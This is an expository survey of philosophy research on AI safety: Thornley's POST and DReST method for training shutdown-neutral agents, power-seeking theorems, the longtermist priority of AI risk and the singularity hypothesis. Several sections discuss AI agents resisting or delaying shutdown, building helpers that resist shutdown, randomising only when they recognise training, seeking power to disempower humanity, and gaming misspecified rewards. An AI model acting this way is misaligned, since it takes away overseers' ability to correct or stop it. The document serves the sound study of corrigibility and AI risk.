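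Suppose an agent can collect two coins in a long trajectory, one coin in a long trajectory, or one coin in a short trajectory. It always chooses two coins over one when both trajectories are long, but it picks at random between the short trajectory and either long one. The agent's preferences are incomplete, because if it ranked the short trajectory exactly equal to both long ones, it would have to rank one coin equal to two.

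### Choices under uncertainty

Outside a toy world, an agent rarely chooses exactly when it will shut down. Instead, it chooses between lotteries over several possible trajectory lengths. POST covers only trajectories, and an agent that applied it directly to the choice between resisting and allowing shutdown might choose at random. Thornley and colleagues argue that capable agents won't face the choice in that form. Blocking a shutdown button might cut the chance of an early shutdown from 99 per cent to 1 per cent, but early and later shutdown both remain possible either way, so the agent chooses between lotteries over the same set of lengths.

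They then add conditions that they expect any competent agent to meet. One is Negative Dominance, under which an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The other conditions rule out circular preferences and certain arbitrary patterns of preference. With POST, these conditions imply that the agent has preferences only between lotteries over exactly the same set of lengths.

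The next principle is that an agent won't pay to shift the odds between outcomes when it has no preference among them. For example, if a shop offers a free ice cream and spins a wheel to choose the flavour, a customer with no preference among the flavours won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. An agent that did pay would be wasting its money, because it could have shifted the same odds for free in other situations, where it picks between those outcomes at random.

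The result is a property called Neutrality. The agent always chooses one option over another if it is better given some possible shutdown time and at least as good given every other, regardless of how either option affects the probability of each shutdown time. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its work, and in those cases the agent allows shutdown.

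In an example that uses numbers from a test question in the June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, an agent is drafting a speech for a mayor. The speech will be scored out of 10. Someone will press the agent's shutdown button after either 60,000 or 110,000 steps, and the agent can use some of its time to make the later press more likely.

| | Press at 60,000 steps | Press at 110,000 steps | Average score |
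|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Delay the press | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its average score delays the press of the shutdown button. A neutral agent compares 4 with 3 and 9 with 8, and leaves the button alone because delay lowers its score by one point no matter when the button is pressed.

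Neutrality doesn't determine what the agent does when an option is better for one length and worse for another. In his 2025 paper, Thornley therefore proved the stronger result that POST and some further conditions imply that the agent maximises expected utility while treating the probabilities of the different lengths as fixed. Suppose the agent could write a speech that scores 5 after an early press and 8 after a late one. If the early press has a probability of 60% and the late one 40%, this averages 6.2 against the original 6.0, so the agent writes it. It still plans sensibly under uncertainty, but it behaves as if it couldn't affect when it is shut down.

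Thornley and colleagues take the Negative Dominance condition from a 2023 paper by the philosopher Harvey Lederman, who spoke at GPI's June 2023 workshop on "Incompleteness, uncertainty, and negative dominance". GPI's programme describes the talk only as presenting a new problem for choices under uncertainty with incomplete preferences. Lederman's paper shows that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, a standard axiom. Independence requires that mixing the same third option into two lotteries, with the same probability, never changes which one the agent prefers.

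Thornley's agents break this axiom. For example, an agent that wants to earn money for its user has no preference between $3 for certain with early shutdown and an even chance of $2 with early shutdown or $5 with late shutdown. If half of each lottery is replaced with $5 and late shutdown, the first becomes an even chance of $3 early or $5 late, and the second becomes a 25 per cent chance of $2 early and a 75 per cent chance of $5 late. The agent now always chooses the first lottery, because it pays more if shutdown is early and the same if shutdown is late. This behaviour is intended, but it means the proposal gives up more of standard decision theory than completeness alone.

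### Training agents to randomise

The training method is a reward function called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. An agent plays the same small game many times in a row, and Thornley and colleagues set the reward for each coin at

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a trajectory of the length it chose. N is the number of times it has already chosen that length in the series, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Repeating a length raises N, which lowers the reward.

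For example, let λ be 0.9, with two lengths available and an agent that always collects every coin it can.

| Run | Short every time | Alternating | Choosing at random (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Total | 3.70 | 4.11 | 4.01 |

Alternating between lengths would get the most reward, but every run looks the same to the agent, so it can't tell which length to choose next. Its best available policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible within that length. Thornley and colleagues proved that this holds for any series of more than one run.

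They tested the method on simple agents that moved around a grid collecting coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A run lasted four steps unless the agent stepped on a delay button, which added four more. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, for 131,072 runs each. The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button and took the most valuable coin. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, and took the 3-coin if they had pressed it and the 2-coin if they hadn't.

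Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on many grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on new grids. The June version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* added two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 2,048 written tasks. Each task offered a better or worse result with normal or extended running time. In the table, usefulness is the share of available coins or points that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often.

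| Agent | Neutrality, without → with DReST | Usefulness, without → with DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agents | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.94 → 0.90 |
| PPO | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.74 |
| A2C | 0.00 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 → 1.00 | 0.94 → 1.00 |

The PPO and A2C agents became more useful on new grids, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. Ordinary agents did better on the grids they had trained on, so the randomness may have kept the DReST agents from overfitting to those grids.

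### Will the pattern survive in capable models?

The more important test is whether agents trained to choose lengths at random also refuse to give anything up to delay shutdown. The June version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested this by giving the two language models 500 questions like the one about the mayor's speech. Neither model had trained on questions involving probabilities. DReST cut the average probability of delaying shutdown from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. For both models, the share of questions on which delay was the most likely answer fell from more than half to less than 1 per cent.

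These results support the theory, because randomness alone would have pushed both models towards 50 per cent. An earlier test on a smaller Llama model was less clear. DReST cut the rate at which the model influenced a human overseer from 91 to 47 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from random choice. But the theory predicts that a neutral agent will never sacrifice anything to influence when it is shut down, and a Qwen model that sampled its answers would still do so about three times in ten. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when delay would have improved its work at every length. It seems to have learned partly to avoid interfering with shutdown rather than to be neutral about it, though this is safer than learning to resist shutdown.

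Both models are small, and the questions state every payoff in the text. Thornley expects POST to carry over to capable agents more easily than human values would, because it is a simple condition and trainers can easily observe how long a trajectory lasts. Cullen and colleagues describe this as an untested hypothesis. A capable model might also recognise when it is in training and randomise only then. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns any recorded run of an agent into a shutdown test, which could make more realistic checks easier.

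Trainers also won't know m, the highest possible score, for most real tasks. When Thornley and colleagues left m out of the formula, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as one coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other. A score of 0.5 is a low bar, since an agent that picks the same length 89 per cent of the time scores about that. They argue that choosing between lengths at random is enough even when the odds are uneven, because the agent still has no reason to give anything up to skew them further.

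### Exploitation and drift

A long-standing objection to incomplete preferences is that others can exploit an agent that has them. Suppose a POST agent holds a long trajectory with two coins. It may swap this for a short trajectory with one coin, since it has no preference between them, and then swap that for a long trajectory with one coin. It has then lost a coin, even though it would have refused to trade the first trajectory directly for the last.

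One reply is that the agent can follow a rule of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. The rule blocks the second swap without making the preferences complete. Adam Bales of GPI examined the broader argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and must therefore act as if it maximises expected utility, which would rule out incomplete preferences. In "Will AI Avoid Exploitation?" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), he concluded that the argument fails. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and treats incomplete preferences as a requirement for safety, using a model in which a machine assists a person and may be told to shut down.

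However, once the agent has given up the two coins, the rule makes it refuse the long trajectory with one coin and keep the short one, just as if it preferred the short one. Over a long series of choices, it could come to behave more and more like an agent with complete preferences. Further training may be a greater danger. The PPO and A2C agents trained with ordinary rewards ended up with a neutrality of zero, so training a POST agent further on ordinary rewards would probably undo the pattern.

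A neutral agent may also build other agents that resist shutdown. A reply in the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST alone doesn't rule this out, since the agent would create helpers if they improved its work at every trajectory length. But exact copies of the agent would be neutral too, and the agent wouldn't spend resources hiding its actions to avoid an early shutdown. This makes such helpers easier to catch, if secrecy uses resources and doesn't help the agent's work in some other way.

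### Does the agent stay useful?

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents safe but sacrifices too much of what they could achieve. The usefulness score in these experiments measures how well an agent does within the length it has chosen, so an agent can get a perfect score while achieving little of what it could have. If pressing the delay button gave access to a thousand coins instead of one, a fully neutral agent would still press it only half the time. He compares this to refusing to pay taxes because you would be better off with the money whether or not you go to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

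Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley answers that agents outside toy worlds will choose between lotteries, and that in such choices a POST agent behaves like an ordinary maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down. Most work doesn't depend on affecting the shutdown time. A person who can't change a library's closing time can still do good research there, and trainers can still reward an agent for finishing sooner.

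The reply fails for jobs that require staying in operation. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral robot won't spend a minute plugging itself in unless it has another reason to, and an agent on a long project won't give up any quality to ask for more time. People could make these decisions for it, though that would be less convenient. Nobody has yet measured how large the loss is on realistic tasks.

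## Whether AI risk should be a longtermist priority

The longtermist case for ranking AI risk among the top priorities has three premises: the future could hold enormous value, AI threatens much of it, and people can act now to reduce the threat. Researchers at GPI argued on both sides. The most persistent critic was David Thorstad, a GPI philosopher who later moved to Vanderbilt University.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2021 GPI working paper, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near term. Reducing existential risk is a leading example, because extinction would prevent everything that might have come later. AI is relevant because many longtermists consider it the largest existential risk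 of this century. One of them, Toby Ord, estimated the total risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

### How much a safer century is worth

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future people count and that the risk is high. He argues that reducing the risk is less valuable when it is high. In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives adds the same value v, the risk of extinction is the same in every century, and nothing of value follows extinction.

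Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century. The expected value of the future is then only 4v, where v is the value of one century, because humanity probably won't last long. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent raises the chance of surviving it by two percentage points. Survival is worth 5v, made up of v for this century and 4v for the future after it, so the reduction in risk is worth 2 per cent of 5v, or 0.1v.

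In this model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.1v whatever the initial risk, so halving a 20 per cent risk is worth the same as halving a 2 per cent risk. Under more pessimistic estimates of the initial risk, each percentage point of reduction is worth less. Removing one point from a 20 per cent risk gains 0.05v, while removing one from a 2 per cent risk gains 0.5v.

If the risk instead falls to 0.1 per cent a century after this century, surviving this century is worth about 1,000v, so the same cut of two percentage points is worth about 20v, or 200 times as much. Thorstad calls this idea, that risk is high now but will soon drop, the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. The table applies his formula to the same cut, from 20 to 18 per cent, for dangerous periods of different lengths.

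| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

Even 0.1v is a tenth of the value of a century, so whether AI risk should be a priority also depends on how much it costs to reduce. In an invented example, a century is worth ten billion lives, and spending a billion dollars on AI safety lowers the chance of extinction this century by one in a million. If the risk stays at 20 per cent a century, the money does as much good as saving 50,000 lives, at $20,000 each. If the risk falls to 0.1 per cent after this century, it does as much good as saving ten million, at $100 each. A health charity that saves a life for $5,000 would do more good per dollar than AI safety in the first case, but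 far less in the second.

Thorstad also tried some assumptions more favourable to longtermism. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its distance from now, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent gains 0.5v, and if value grows with the square of that distance, the cut gains 4.5v. Lowering the risk by a tenth in every century, rather than only in this one, gains just five-ninths of v. None of these assumptions adds nearly as much value as assuming that risk falls in later centuries.

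An EA Forum post, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that nobody has to be sure of such a fall to value the cut highly. Someone who gives the fall a 10 per cent chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20 per cent, should value the cut at about 2.1v, 21 times the pessimist's figure. Thorstad can avoid this conclusion only if a safe future is very unlikely, not merely unproven.

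### Would aligned AI make later centuries safe?

Thorstad examined three reasons for expecting risk to fall and found all of them too weak. Humanity might grow wiser, but he thinks familiar trends such as international cooperation are far too modest to lower the risk a hundredfold. Settlements in space would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the combined risk from all natural causes at only one in ten thousand this century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a machine able to control all life on Earth.

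The third reason is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020. Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner modeled consumption as the source of danger, when most pessimists worry about new technology, and assumed that societies would spend the right amount on safety. In Aschenbrenner's later version with Philip Trammell, risk can depend on technology. Real governments may still spend too little, since each country would rather leave the cost to others.

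Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, mentioning it only in a footnote as too complicated for one paper. This is a serious omission for the question of AI's priority. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, points out that humanity would have to reduce all the risks, not just one. Aligned superintelligence is one of the few proposals that might do this, by managing engineered diseases, weapons and rival AI systems together. If AI is both the greatest danger and the means of ending the dangerous period, that period will probably be short, which puts humanity near the left of the table. That would give AI a claim to priority that asteroids don't have.

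According to the Global Priorities Institute's programme, William D'Alessandro's talk at the December 2022 workshop started from a result by Christian Tarsney, that longtermist projects can have higher expected value than near-term ones only if the rate of extinction risk eventually falls almost to zero. Some people expect that to happen once humanity has settled the galaxy and built aligned AI. D'Alessandro asked what could still cause extinction then.

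His question matters because, in the table, the cut is worth 2v at most if aligned AI leaves a risk of 1 per cent a century, compared with 200v if it leaves 0.01 per cent. A single AI system in charge of the world's safety would also be a new source of risk, because nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. There is no good way to estimate the remaining risk, but a 10 per cent chance that it would be tiny doesn't seem unreasonable. On the figures above, that chance is enough to make the first premise strong.

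### Why AI systems might seek power

Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini survey the case that AI is dangerous in "Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk" (*Philosophy Compass*, 2024). They discuss two main arguments, one about AI systems that seek power and one about AI systems that rapidly improve themselves.

The argument about power relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources, improving oneself and avoiding shutdown help with almost any final goal. In a leading version, Joe Carlsmith argued that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong reasons to do so, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive. He argued that some of the misaligned agents will then seek power over people and disempower humanity, which would be an existential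 catastrophe. The strength of the argument depends on all of these steps together.

The underlying theory of AI goals comes from Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. According to the Global Priorities Institute's programme, Olle Häggström told the July 2019 workshop that this theory was pretty much the only serious attempt to think systematically about what goals a superintelligent machine would have. But he had doubts about whether it was valid and how widely it applied.

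Thorstad (2024) pointed out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that AI agents would want power enough to disempower humanity for it, which instrumental convergence alone does not establish.

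Several researchers have tried to prove something like this mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best-known theorem in 2021, and a simple case shows the idea. Suppose an agent can either be switched off or stay on and reach one of two other situations. Being switched off comes top in only two of the six possible rankings of these three outcomes. If staying on could lead to 99 situations, being switched off would come top in 1 per cent of rankings. In this sense, most possible goals favour staying on and keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

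Thorstad first objects that an agent that wants to stay switched on doesn't necessarily want to take over. Power in the theorem means only the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that ability to save whales, for example. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the theory with a more general model, in which an agent has randomly chosen goals and maximises expected utility. He finds that power is useful for most goals, but that it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction that agents will pursue power is more reliable for those with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since an agent that could bring about any outcome could achieve whatever it wanted. These are the systems that people worry about most, so Thorstad's objection is weakest where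 the concern is greatest.

Thorstad also objects that engineers don't pick goals at random, and develops this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) with an example in which he meets an old woman who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of possible rankings that put a crime first, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, the number of dangerous goals an AI system could have is little evidence of which goals training will give it.

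This is a strong objection to counting goals, and it also applies to Tarsney's model. Tarsney replies that a default tendency still matters if developers can't be confident, before they release a system, that training has removed it. He thinks it is unclear how hard that will be. Thorstad makes a similar objection to an older theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent strips resources from any region of the universe that it cares too little about. He argues that the designers decide how much the agent cares about the region where people live, and could make it care a great deal.

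Another objection is that the threat may be easy to fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there is optimal for most goals. Either engineers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a clever agent will treat the Dreamland states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. The second answer is surely right, and it means that the theorem's conclusion depends partly on how the modeller divides the world into states.

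Thorstad's last two objections are that the theorems use very simple forms of learning to model agents wise enough to defeat humanity, and that they leave out moral understanding and motivation. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

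However, a system can understand a moral reason without acting on it, and a model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it will do during a task. Simple agents have learned the wrong goals. Researchers rewarded one agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. Thorstad replies that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment that a catastrophe would require, and that systems with broader training should make fewer such mistakes. But fewer mistakes may still be too many if the systems are much more powerful.

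### Could AI rapidly improve itself?

The other main argument in the survey is the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they far surpass people. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which GPI first released in 2022.

He first argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict explosive growth over many orders of magnitude, because such claims are extraordinary and similar ones have failed before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. This is a good reason to distrust extrapolation, but AI could become dangerous long before it was thousands of times as intelligent as people, so a much smaller burst of growth might be enough.

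His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research in the United States fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

Diminishing returns may not prevent an explosion, as the chip figures show. If capacity doubled every two years, chips became about three million times as powerful over the same period. If AI had done the research, and chips twice as powerful could run twice as many AI researchers, the supply of researchers would also have grown three-million-fold, while the work needed only 18 times as many. This fits Trammell and Korinek's view that progress in semiconductors could accelerate if chip-making needed nothing from other industries.

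Thorstad's third reason is that bottlenecks limit self-improvement, much as weak links limit an economy. If one-tenth of the work in a process stays at the old speed, the whole process can run at most ten times as fast. Thorstad adds that better hardware depends on mines, factories and power supplies, which nobody could make thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is probably the best of Thorstad's reasons, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year, too fast for governments to keep up.

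Fourth, Thorstad points to physical limits. Transistors are already about ten atoms wide, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Growth must eventually stop, but this matters for safety only if it stops before AI becomes dangerous. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible on very little energy.

Thorstad's fifth reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. For instance, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But these ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR has since supplied one, the length of the tasks that AI systems can handle. That length has doubled at a steady rate, whereas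 a singularity would need the doublings to come faster and faster, but steady doubling still greatly weakens this reason.

The evidence up to 2026 has weakened Thorstad's points about diminishing returns and slow gains, though his point about bottlenecks stands. He accepts that some newer arguments for AI risk, including Carlsmith's, don't depend on a singularity. But slower progress would give people more time to react and rival AI projects more time to compete, so it would be harder for one system to dominate the world.

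### When to act, and who should pay

Slower progress also makes acting now less urgent. Thorstad notes that safety methods for today's systems may be useless for later ones, just as methods for older rule-based programs would not help much with modern AI. Later generations may also be richer and better informed.

At the July 2019 workshop, Lewis Ho modelled the choice of when to start AI safety research. Starting early leaves more time for the research, but researchers who start later know more and work more efficiently. Ho treated progress in AI as a count that goes up at unpredictable times, and asked when a policymaker should begin and how valuable better forecasts would be.

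An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose breakthroughs come at random, one every five years on average, and the third from now will bring dangerous AI. Safety research takes five years. If it begins today, there is an 8 per cent chance that dangerous AI arrives first. If it begins after the next breakthrough, the chance is 26 per cent. Waiting is better only if researchers learn enough from the breakthrough to finish in about two years, which would cut the chance to 6 per cent. Ho also considered a philanthropist who wants to maximise total wellbeing and influences public policy so that her money does more good.

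In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?: Longtermism's Limited Role*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments don't need longtermism to justify spending much more now on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports it. They also think a strong longtermist policy would demand sacrifices from the present generation that voters in a democracy would not accept. The paper appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Thorstad edited with Greaves and Jacob Barrett, according to the Global Priorities Institute's publication list.

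Governments routinely put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, for example when they decide whether to make a road safer. Suppose a country of 300 million people will pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. A programme that lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing everyone there by one in 100,000 prevents 3,000 expected deaths, so it is worth up to $30 billion even without counting future generations.

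Thorstad's argument about the value of the future doesn't affect this calculation, and he says it does little to challenge projects whose benefits to people alive today justify their cost. His doubts about the threat do matter, because the programme is worth $30 billion only if it lowers the risk by that much. Cost-benefit analysis also sets a lower standard than the longtermist argument, since it can show that a government should pay for AI safety without showing that someone with a limited budget should choose it over everything else.
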